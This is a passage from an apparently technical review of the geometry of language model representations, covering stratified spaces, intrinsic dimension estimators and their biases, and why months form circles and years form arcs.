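until the ball fills the second piece. On logarithmic axes the slope is 1 up to the join. It drops to 0 just past the join, because the new area is tiny at first, and by r = 2 it has climbed to about 2.4. It is never a steady 2.

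The theorem can still hold because its definition of volume allows any density of points, so a suitable density on the second piece produces the required curve. This freedom also makes the result much less informative, because even a straight line can produce any of these curves if its points are dense in some places and sparse in others. The theorem shows that stratified spaces can match many growth curves, but it doesn't justify inferring strata from a curve with several slopes.

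### Rules about time as a reward

Curry and Speranzon asked whether strata come from an agent's surroundings and reward. They used signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Each rule has a robustness score, which measures by how much the rule holds or fails. For the rule "x is at least 5", the score is x − 5, so it is 2 when x is 7 and −1 when x is 4. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "eventually" takes the highest score within a time window.

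In the first game, the agent had to be in a green square at some point between steps 92 and 165. The square appeared filled during that window and empty outside it. The agent received the robustness score as its reward at the end of each game. In a second game, it also had to stay out of a red square throughout.

Curry and Speranzon recorded 250 runs of the first game, which gave 48,500 256-dimensional vectors, about 7,600 of them distinct. Projected into three dimensions, the vectors formed an hourglass, with images of the empty square in one half and images of the filled square in the other. They then reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions and applied HADES, a method for detecting singularities. HADES flagged points at the neck of the hourglass, along with some from late in the runs that may lie on a boundary. This is the best evidence so far that pieces of a learned representation meet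 at a singularity.

The neck may result more from the input than from the reward. Each token combined the current image with the ten most recent frames, so for about ten steps after the square filled or emptied, the tokens contained images from before and after the change. These mixtures could form a thin bridge between two clouds even if the agent had learned nothing about the rule. Curry and Speranzon did not compare agents that saw the same images but received different rewards. HADES ran out of memory on the second game, which had about 12,000 distinct vectors, and the researchers acknowledge that their claim is weaker there.

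### Images as a union of manifolds

Strata in a network might come from its inputs. In an earlier paper, *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that a set of images is a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. For example, a handwritten 8 can probably vary in more ways than a handwritten 1, so the manifold of 8s should have a higher dimension.

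The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that the pieces are disconnected. Brown and colleagues tested this with generators, networks that turn random noise into images. They proved that a continuous generator whose noise comes from a connected space can only produce a connected set of images. If the real images form separate pieces, one generator must also produce images in the gaps, and a separate generator for each class should do better with the same amount of computation. They measured quality with a score where lower is better, and used randomly chosen groups as a control.

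| Images | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FMNIST (clothes) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Separate generators clearly helped on three of the five datasets. On SVHN the random groups did slightly better than the real classes, though the differences were within the error. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images in each class. In support of this, they got 134.3 when they grouped the images with a clustering algorithm. But even the good results are only indirect evidence of gaps, because a generator that draws only one kind of object has an easier task whether or not the kinds are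 connected.

The second part is that dimension varies between the pieces. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension differed widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and they changed little with the number of neighbours. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher dimensions were somewhat harder to classify, with a correlation between dimension and accuracy of −0.24 to −0.27. Giving those classes more weight in training raised accuracy from 61.38% to 61.77%. Generators with a different dimension for each cluster did better than generators with the same dimension for all on artificial images made to have very different dimensions, but no better on real images.

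The union of manifolds is a weaker claim than the stratified view because the manifolds don't touch. Brown and colleagues say that dimension could also vary within a connected piece, which their hypothesis does not cover. In their 2026 work on generative models, Martinez and colleagues consider strata that cross.

The hypothesis also concerns the images themselves, not a network's representations of them. A layer can flatten a surface into a curve or bring two separate pieces together, so strata in the data need not be preserved in the representations. The two game studies come closest to examining the hypothesis inside a network, since their tokens are images, but neither compares dimensions in the images with dimensions in the representations. Curry and Speranzon knew of no study that had traced strata from one to the other.

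### Changes of rank

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "stratified" in a different sense. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, they report strata in the output of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They added noise to the representations of texts about concepts such as months and chemical elements, and recorded how strongly each of the autoencoder's atoms responded. They then multiplied the table of responses by its transpose and estimated the rank of the resulting matrix by counting its singular values above a threshold. As the noise grew, the rank varied by between 57% and 142%, depending on the model. They take this variation as proof of a stratified structure.

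Matrices of this kind form a stratified space, with one stratum for each rank. For two-by-two matrices, the space is a solid cone, with rank 0 at the tip, rank 1 on the surface and rank 2 inside. But this follows from linear algebra alone. When noise changes the rank, a single summary matrix moves from one stratum to another. That does not show that the representations themselves lie on pieces of different dimension, and noise that switches atoms on or off could change the rank whether or not they do.

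### Holes in the cloud of a sentence

Holes are another feature of shape that researchers can look for without assuming a single flat space. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, treated the tokens of one sentence as a cloud of points at a given layer and counted its holes with persistent homology, the ball-growing method that Jakubowski and colleagues used on word vectors. They combined the counts into a score called perforation:

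φ = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …

H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ is the number of enclosed cavities, and later terms count higher-dimensional holes, each weighted by the logarithm of the next prime. The surface of a ball has one cavity and no loops, so φ = log 3. The surface of a ring doughnut has two independent loops and one cavity, so φ = 2 log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Because the only prime factorization of 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, one can recover the separate counts from the score.

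Fitz and colleagues first trained LSTMs, a type of gated recurrent network, on English, German and Japanese. Over about 20 rounds of training, the average perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens, while the perforation of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero. A score of 15 would mean about 22 loops if there were no other holes. When they trained the same kind of network on random sequences of words, the perforation of the hidden states stayed near zero, even when common words kept their usual frequencies.

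In a Pythia transformer with 70 million parameters, by contrast, perforation dropped early in training and then stayed below 2 in every layer. In the middle layers of a convolutional language model, where each position receives input only from nearby ones, it settled between 3 and 6. Fitz and colleagues suggest that transformer representations have few holes because the transformer's blocks are fully connected, which lets the representations fill something like a solid ball. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the three designs also differ in other ways and Pythia had different training data.

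A lack of holes in transformer representations doesn't conflict with the circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months. Those circles appear when a researcher collects representations of, for example, all seven days from many texts, whereas a single sentence rarely mentions more than one or two. Perforation also doesn't measure strata, since it is log 2 for a circle, which has no singularities, and 0 for an open book, which has them.

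## Whether changes in local dimension are real or come from the measurement

Most of the evidence for strata consists of estimated dimensions that differ between tokens, images or texts. But an estimator works from the distances between a limited number of points, so its result also depends on how many points there are, how noisy they are and how evenly they fill the space. Any of these can change the estimate while the true dimension stays the same.

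The usual target is the pointwise dimension. If μ(B(x, r)) is the probability that a random data point falls within distance r of x, then

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0

This is the slope of the volume growth curve at vanishingly small radii, whereas every method has to measure at some larger distance.

### Ratios, pairs and axes

Nearest-neighbour methods use ratios of distances. Suppose the points around x lie evenly in d dimensions, and let T₁ and T₂ be the distances from x to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the probability that T₁ is less than uT₂ is uᵈ, for u between 0 and 1. It follows that log(T₂/T₁) has an average of 1/d. The TwoNN estimator inverts this average over n points:

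d̂ = n / Σ log(T₂/T₁)

A related estimator, usually called the MLE (maximum likelihood estimator), compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all the nearer ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that both estimators are meant to estimate the pointwise dimension.

The median of T₂/T₁ is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions the estimate therefore depends on tiny differences between distances, and anything that makes the distances more equal raises the estimated dimension.

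The correlation dimension is the slope, on logarithmic axes, of the share of point pairs that lie within distance ε of each other, plotted against ε. It gives one number for the whole cloud, so it cannot show where the dimension changes. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) applies it to the hidden states of a small DeepSeek model as it writes and reports fractal structure, especially in the last layers. Fractals typically have non-integer dimensions, but a cloud made of lines and surfaces would also give a slope between 1 and 2 over a limited range of distances.

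Local PCA takes the k nearest neighbours of a point and counts the principal axes needed to capture a chosen share of their variance. The table compares how the methods can fail.

| Method | Few points | Noise | Longer distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume growth curve | Too few neighbours to count at short range | Slope too high at distances below the size of the noise | Curvature and uneven density change the slope |
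| Nearest-neighbour ratios | Estimate too low in high dimensions | Estimate too high if neighbours are closer than the size of the noise | Less random error, but more effect from uneven density |
| Correlation dimension | The number of pairs limits the slope | Slope too high at short distances | Slope falls to zero near the width of the cloud |
| Local PCA | Never more than k − 1 axes | Extra axes if noise exceeds the variance left over | Extra axes from curvature |

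The shortage of points is severe in high dimensions. If n points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the nearest one to the centre is typically at a distance of about n^(−1/d). For 5,000 points, that is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.84 in fifty. A "local" estimate in fifty dimensions therefore extends over most of the cloud's radius.

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the MLE on clouds of 5,000 points that filled balls of known dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the error. The number of points also limits the correlation dimension that can be measured. To follow a slope of D over a tenfold range of distances, the number of pairs has to grow by a factor of 10ᴰ. Three thousand points form about 4.5 million pairs, so D cannot exceed about 6.7 over that range.

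Noise accumulates over coordinates. An error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves a point by 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. Noise also adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which pushes the ratios between distances towards 1 and raises the dimension estimate. Researchers can reduce this effect by measuring at longer distances, but then curvature and uneven density matter more.

### A plane that seems to change dimension

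Suppose points lie in a plane and their density at distance r from a chosen point is proportional to rᵃ, with a greater than −2. The number within radius r is then proportional to

∫₀ʳ sᵃ · 2πs ds = 2π r²⁺ᵃ / (2 + a)

If density on a plane varies as distance to the power a, the volume growth curve has slope 2 + a. The slope is 3 if density rises in proportion to distance and 1 if it falls in inverse proportion, although the plane has dimension 2 in both cases.

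If the density at the point is neither zero nor infinite and varies smoothly, the slope returns to 2 at small enough radii. The table shows two such cases, both with constant density up to r = 1. Beyond that, the density falls as 1/r in one case and rises as r in the other.

| Radius | Count, falling density | Slope | Count, rising density | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 2.00 |
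| 1 | 3.14 | 2.00 | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 9.42 | 1.33 | 17.8 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 1.14 | 135 | 2.98 |
| 8 | 47.1 | 1.07 | 1,073 | 3.00 |

Both clouds lie in a flat plane, but the one with falling density gives almost the same pattern as a noisy line. The one with rising density gives a rising slope, which is treated as evidence against a fibre bundle in the volume growth test. The theorem behind the test allows the density to vary, but its limits on growth hold only for small r. A token in the middle of a sparse patch could therefore fail the test without being near a singularity.

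The estimated dimension depends on how density changes with distance. Robinson and colleagues associate a higher dimension at a token with greater density around it, but doubling the density everywhere doubles every count and leaves the slope unchanged.

Nearest-neighbour ratios have the same weakness. With density rᵃ, the probability that T₁ is less than uT₂ becomes u²⁺ᵃ, and the methods return 2 + a. TwoNN should be affected least in practice, because density can change only a little over the short distance between the first neighbour and the second. Local PCA still finds two equal axes, because the density is the same in every direction. If local PCA finds no change of dimension at a token where the growth curve bends, uneven density is a likely explanation for the bend.

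In high dimensions, density can change very quickly with distance. Consider a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in 400 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis. The growth curve measured from its centre has a slope of 400 at very short radii, but nearly all the points lie between 18 and 22 units away. At a radius of 20, which encloses about half the points, the slope is about 22. The slope falls even though the cloud has no strata or curvature, so the similar fall in GPT-2's median slope from smaller to larger radii is weak evidence of strata by itself.

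### Common words and barely trained tokens

Training changes the vectors of common tokens far more often than those of rare ones, which could make the token table uneven. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked token embeddings across saved copies of several models, leaving out the earliest part of training. They measured each token's average distance from its own mean position. Common tokens moved less in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, where the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of token frequency was about −0.5. The correlation was much weaker in two EuroBERT models (−0.2 and 0.1), perhaps because of their different training task and balanced mix of languages. Bernas and colleagues also cite earlier findings that common tokens have shorter vectors.

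If rare tokens keep more random movement, they may scatter in many directions and get high estimates, while common tokens lie closer together. The density around a token between the two groups would then change with distance. This would fit the groups in GPT-2's table, where weekdays and months have low dimensions and word fragments have high ones. But Bernas and colleagues measured how individual tokens move during training, not the spacing between tokens, and they did not compare that movement with estimates of dimension. A correlation of −0.5 also leaves three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

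Tokens that almost never occur in the training text are a more extreme case, because they keep much of their random starting vectors. A group of them could have a very high local dimension regardless of the structure of language. Robinson and colleagues note that the irregular tokens in Pythia are nearly all word fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own. In Pythia and Llemma, the tokens with unusually low dimensions often contain spaces or non-printing characters. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are sensitive to text layout, but some of these tokens may just be rare.

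The ambiguity score that Jakubowski and colleagues used had almost no correlation with word frequency, which is some evidence against frequency as the explanation, although the score came from a different kind of word vector. A more direct test is possible because Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public. Researchers could count how often each token occurs in it and compare irregular tokens with others of the same frequency.

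### Whether the estimates track dimension at all

Many studies find that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of a network and falls in the later ones. Researchers often interpret the rise as a phase in which the network builds abstractions. In a broader criticism, Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

Their proof uses the fact that most layers are Lipschitz. This means that there is a constant L such that

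|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for all inputs x and y. (Standard attention satisfies this only for bounded inputs.) A layer of this kind maps every point within distance r of x to within Lr of f(x). The ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. When r goes to zero, the constant L stops mattering, so the pointwise dimension after the layer is at most the dimension before it. The same argument applies separately to each piece of a union of manifolds. In a ResNet-34 image classifier, the estimates rose even when Schulte and Rügamer looked at one class of image at a time.

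They then looked for the cause of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They applied Gride, a method related to TwoNN that also compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, to the last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Adding an equal amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1. For example, adding 3 to distances of 1 and 2 gives 4 and 5, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.25.

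The number of coordinates was the same in every layer, and the average cosine similarity barely changed, so neither could explain the rise. The vectors did get longer along with the distances, but simply enlarging the whole cloud would multiply all distances equally and leave their ratios alone. A better match was the von Neumann entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal axis. If m axes have equal shares, S is log m. The entropy rose and fell across the layers in almost the same pattern as the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are better read as a measure of how widely variance is spread over linear directions.

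The criticism correctly warns against reading a rise in the estimate as a gain in true dimension, but it is less convincing as a claim that the estimates contain no information about shape. For example, a strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide has dimension 2, but an estimate from only 1,000 points in it gives about 1. A layer that stretches the width by a factor of 10,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz and the true dimension is still 2, but the estimate correctly describes a change at the distances where there are data.

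The theorem is also harder to apply to the last token of a prompt, because that token's representation in each layer depends on the previous layer's representations of all the tokens in the prompt, not only its own. For instance, if every prompt ends in "the", the last tokens all start with the same embedding, apart from any position information. Attention then separates them, so the dimension of the set of last-token representations can really rise. This problem does not affect the image classifiers, because Schulte and Rügamer used the complete output of each layer.

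Strictly, the true dimension for text is always zero, even over all possible prompts, because the set of possible prompts is countable and countable sets have dimension zero. The criticism is therefore weaker against studies that state the range of distances their estimates describe. It also concerns comparisons between layers, whereas the stratified view depends on differences between points in the same layer.

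### Which findings conflict

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) estimated both the nonlinear and the linear dimension of the last-token representations of 10,000 sentences. They used TwoNN for the nonlinear estimate and PCA, with a threshold of 99% of the variance, for the linear one. The table compares their results with three others that seem to disagree about how many dimensions there are and whether the number varies.

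| Source | Points | Method | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings | Volume growth curve at each token | Median of 389 at smaller radii, 14 at larger ones |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | About 1,800 representations per layer, from all positions in the text | TwoNN, one figure per layer | Peak of 19 to 22 in six models |
| *Less is More* | 60,000 representations from RoBERTa's last layer | TwoNN in neighbourhoods of 128 points | Varies widely between tokens |
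| Lee and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 sentences | TwoNN, and PCA at 99% of the variance | Around 10, and around 1,000 |

A nonlinear dimension of 10 and a linear dimension of 1,000 can both be correct, since they measure different things. Lee and colleagues found that the linear dimension grew in proportion to D, the number of coordinates in the model, while the nonlinear estimate hardly changed. A small amount of evenly spread variance could explain this. Suppose ten axes hold 98% of the variance and the other 2% is spread over all D axes. Reaching 99% then takes about half of the axes, or roughly 2,000 when D is 4,096. By a rough calculation, the same 2% would raise a TwoNN estimate for 10,000 points only from 10 to about 12. The high linear dimension is therefore weak evidence of strong curvature.

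As a partial control, Lee and colleagues also generated sentences with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each, then tied neighbouring slots together so that a sentence involved 12, 6, 4 or 3 independent choices. In trained models, the nonlinear estimates reflected the number of choices when the sentences made sense, while the linear dimension reflected the variety of word combinations even in shuffled text. A choice between 50 words is not a continuous coordinate, so the estimates need not equal the number of choices, but the result shows that they can respond to a known change in the input.

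Most of the disagreement between the results for the token embedding table and those in *Latent Semantic Manifolds* arises because they describe different point clouds, as that paper points out. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* studies representations after the first layer, while Robinson and colleagues studied the embeddings stored before it. The number of points also differs greatly, and 1,800 points are far too few to measure a dimension of several hundred.

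TwoNN averages 1/d over a layer's points, so if half of them have a local dimension of 5 and half have 50, it returns about 9. The figures of 19 to 22 are therefore compatible with the wide spread in *Less is More*. They may be similar across models partly because about 1,800 points were used for every model, since both estimators underestimate high dimensions.

The claim of low curvature is harder to assess. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* measures curvature by the share of local variance outside the main principal axes, which was of the order of 10⁻⁵ in the larger models. That share depends heavily on the number of neighbours, k, because k − 1 axes always capture all the variance, and the paper's description of the measurement does not give k. If the 1,800 points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest the centre would be about 0.69 of the way to the edge. A neighbourhood of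 that size is too wide to show whether the cloud is smooth at short range.

The paper names a useful check, whether the estimate changes with neighbourhood size, but its experiments don't include it. The MLE uses more neighbours than TwoNN and gave peaks 20% to 39% higher. The paper attributes the difference to a known bias, but a real dependence on scale could also cause it.

The spread of estimates in *Less is More* also needs explaining. With 128 points, TwoNN has a random error of about 9%, so a constant dimension of 10 would mostly give estimates between 8 and 12. The effect of repeated words that Osman and colleagues found could widen this range. In a sample of 60,000 tokens, any word that makes up more than about one in 470 tokens could fill a 128-point neighbourhood with its own occurrences.

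Another result in *Less is More* avoids this problem because it compares the same texts before and after training. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a set of dialogues lowered the average estimate for unseen dialogues from the same source by 1.19 standard deviations, compared with about 0.1 for Wikipedia and Reddit. Word frequencies cannot explain the drop, since they did not change. The model's representations of those dialogues did change, but the change may have been in density instead of dimension.

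The remaining conflict is over whether the representations in a given layer form one smooth manifold or several strata. Settling it would require estimating local dimension at several distances from the same points, with equal numbers of occurrences of each word.

### Controls that could settle the question

The most useful comparison would be a synthetic cloud with no strata. For a token table, researchers could draw the same number of points from a Gaussian whose variance along each principal axis matches the table's, and rescale them to match the lengths of the real vectors. A second cloud could lie on a curved manifold of fixed dimension and reproduce the way density changes around each token. If these clouds gave the same range of slopes and as many rejections as the real table, strata would not be needed to explain the results. Researchers should also run the test on clouds with known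 singularities, such as a sparse sum of directions, to measure how often it finds them.

Running several estimators on the same tokens would help separate real changes in local dimension from effects of the measurement. A real change from a curve to a surface should appear in local PCA, neighbour ratios and growth curves over overlapping ranges of distances. Schulte and Rügamer also suggest checking that a new estimator's results do not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The strip example suggests that even a good estimator could fail this check with a limited number of points.

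Retraining models would provide the strongest evidence. Researchers could train several copies of a small model from different random starting points and check whether the same tokens have irregular neighbourhoods each time. They could also change the training text. Replacing a random half of the occurrences of "monitor" with a new token would halve the word's frequency without changing its meanings. Replacing both "banana" and "door" with one new token would create a word with two unrelated meanings. If ambiguity causes the irregularities, merged tokens like this should have irregular neighbourhoods more often than unambiguous tokens of the same frequency.

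## Where curved arrangements come from

In ordinary text, "January" occurs near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that such regularities are enough to produce both the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found and the curve of years. Their proof applies to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on how often words occur near each other. It is less clear how far the explanation applies to language models, and whether a model uses a curve with such a simple cause.

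### Twelve months and one matrix

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. Karkada and colleagues work with the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec, a standard program for training word embeddings, approximately finds vectors whose dot products match these entries. The match is exact if the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues. The entries for the twelve months then determine how the months are arranged, apart from rotations and reflections.

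The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, counted the shorter way round the year. March and May, for example, have the same entry as November and January. Suppose the entry c(n) for months that are n apart is 1 when n = 0 and halves with each additional month, down to 1/64 when n = 6.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Take the list whose j-th number is cos(2πkj/12), a wave with k cycles per year. Multiplying it by row i of the matrix gives

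Σ c(n) cos(2πk(i + n)/12) = cos(2πki/12) · Σ c(n) cos(2πkn/12)

where n runs over the twelve intervals from −5 to 6. Expanding the left side also produces sine terms, but those for n and −n cancel because c(n) = c(−n). The sum on the right is the same for every row, so the wave is an eigenvector and the sum is its eigenvalue λₖ. The same argument works for sines.

PCA turns the eigenvectors into coordinates by scaling each one by the square root of its eigenvalue. The pair with k = 1 therefore places month j at

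√(λ₁/6) · (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

This is a circle with adjacent months 30° apart. The other waves add dimensions, except the constant one (k = 0), which PCA removes by centring the data.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

In this example the circle accounts for less than half of the variance. The months span 11 dimensions, and the circle is their projection onto the plane that captures the most variance. The waves with two cycles a year make the loop rise and fall twice along a third axis, like the rim of a saddle. This would explain why the Mistral loops rose and fell when Modell and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions.

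Symmetry alone does not guarantee the circle; the similarity between months also has to fall steadily as the interval between them grows. If each month were as similar to the opposite month as to itself, the one-cycle waves would have an eigenvalue of zero, and January would land on the same point as July.

### Why years form an arc

Years do not wrap around, so the first and last years in a sequence have close neighbours on only one side. Karkada and colleagues prove that if similarity falls off as e^(−distance/σ), the axes are still sine and cosine waves, but with a non-integer number of cycles.

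Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, had already solved an almost identical problem. For points spread evenly from t = 0 to t = 1, with similarity e^(−distance), they found that the first two axes are approximately sin(3.67(t − ½)) and cos(6.39(t − ½)). The formula from Karkada and colleagues gives the same two numbers when σ = 2, because their sequence, which runs from −1 to 1, is twice as long.

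| Position t | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| ¼ | −0.79 | −0.03 |
| ½ | 0 | 1.00 |
| ¾ | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −1.00 |

The first axis puts the points in order and the second separates the middle from both ends, so the points form an arc when plotted on the two axes. The coordinate on the first axis reaches its maximum shortly before the end of the sequence, which makes the tips of the arc curl inwards like those of a horseshoe. Scaling by the eigenvalues flattens the arc, and later axes add oscillations.

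### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The entries for pairs of different months closely followed the symmetric pattern. In the resulting embeddings, the months formed a circle, the 365 calendar dates a closed loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 an open curve. The waves had the predicted frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not the predicted absolute sizes, because about half of M's eigenvalues are negative on real text. The researchers show that the waves still arise if the positive and negative parts of M are each symmetric.

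They computed these embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training them with word2vec, so the experiment mainly tests whether real text is symmetric enough, which it is with some exceptions. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so they left it out when computing the axes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss.

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, showed the same circle and open curve. "May" stayed out of place in every layer when the prompt was only the month's name, but this distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt began "The month of the year is". A fixed word vector cannot adjust to context in this way. Years with the same final digits also had similar representations, because Gemma reads each digit as a separate token.

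The evidence for language models is that the predicted shapes resemble the observed ones, and two earlier results show its limits. Exact translation symmetry would make every one-year step equally long, but Modell and colleagues found that recent years are farther apart in GPT-2. Tiblias and colleagues found that the same dates formed a circle or separate clusters in one model, depending on the question. The model's training text was the same for both arrangements, so its statistics may explain a default arrangement but not how the model changes it for a task.

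### Erasing the month pairs

If the circle only copied the entries for pairs of months, erasing those entries should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set every such pair to the level expected by chance, which makes its entry in M zero, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment changed the table of statistics and not the text.)

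They explain this by the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, each word i has a typical time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. Averaging over the year gives pair statistics that depend only on tᵢ − tⱼ, so in this model translation symmetry no longer has to be assumed. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the month pairs always make up just 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, erasing those entries hardly changes the leading waves. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps mainly the leading waves, so it restores much of the erased information.

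A smaller experiment supports this explanation. With the month pairs still erased, a matrix of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, chosen for their similarity to the months, gave the circle again. A matrix of the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" left the months out of order. Randomly chosen words also helped, but it took more of them to reach the same accuracy.

### Correlated words and limited room

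Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained a circle of months from a different kind of network and also found conditions under which it disappears. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia. They then trained an autoencoder to compress these 10,000 zeros and ones into m numbers and rebuild them. The rebuilt value for word i is

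ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its vector, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum over the other words is interference, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise. But interference between words that often occur together can help. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, so the presence of "December" raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas", which is often correct. A passage that mentions all twelve months does not produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions from around the circle almost cancel.

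The effect can be large. The autoencoder could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in real passages, where related words helped, it accounted for more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present.

The months formed a circle when m was 1,000 but not when m was larger. A simpler experiment shows the same change with 12 artificial features, whose cyclic correlations stayed fixed as the number of dimensions varied. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

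Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, favours the arrangements based on correlation. Storing d features separately takes a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared axes takes only m.

In Karkada and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the circle remains regardless of the number of dimensions. The results differ because word embeddings are trained to reproduce the similarities between words, while the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the words themselves, which it does best with perpendicular vectors when it has enough dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers should consider the training objective and the distribution of the features when interpreting an observed shape.

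Correlations in the inputs could also explain why different models have similar circles. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares toy models that had to fit six classes into two dimensions. When the inputs were correlated in a global pattern, the similarities between classes had an average correlation of 0.92 across models, compared with 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated.

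However, a circle can form without any correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, using each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers appeared together more often than any others. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. Accuracy was 94% with only those coordinates kept and 3% with them removed.

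One suggested test is to check whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. If there are no correlations, they cannot have caused the shape. But the test is inconclusive for a language model's representations of the months of the year, because the correlations exist and a circle could also help the model with calendar arithmetic.

### Horseshoes and phantom waves

Statisticians knew long before these studies that smoothly varying similarity produces arcs and waves. Diaconis and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. This method places points on a map so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. The dissimilarity between two members rose with the share of votes on which they disagreed, but more slowly as that share grew. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each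 party, with members roughly in order of ideology along each.

In Diaconis and colleagues' model of the votes, however, the members of each party stand on a straight line from left to right. Exact distances would have reproduced the line, and they attribute the bend to having reliable information only about short distances. They also cite examples from other fields, including an ecological survey of Belgium in which a horseshoe arose from a gradient that closely followed altitude.

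PCA can produce waves in a similar way. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", in which PCA finds oscillating components in smooth signals that are shifted in time, even if nothing oscillates. An example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how. Suppose all neurons have the same response z(t), but each has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Then

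aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

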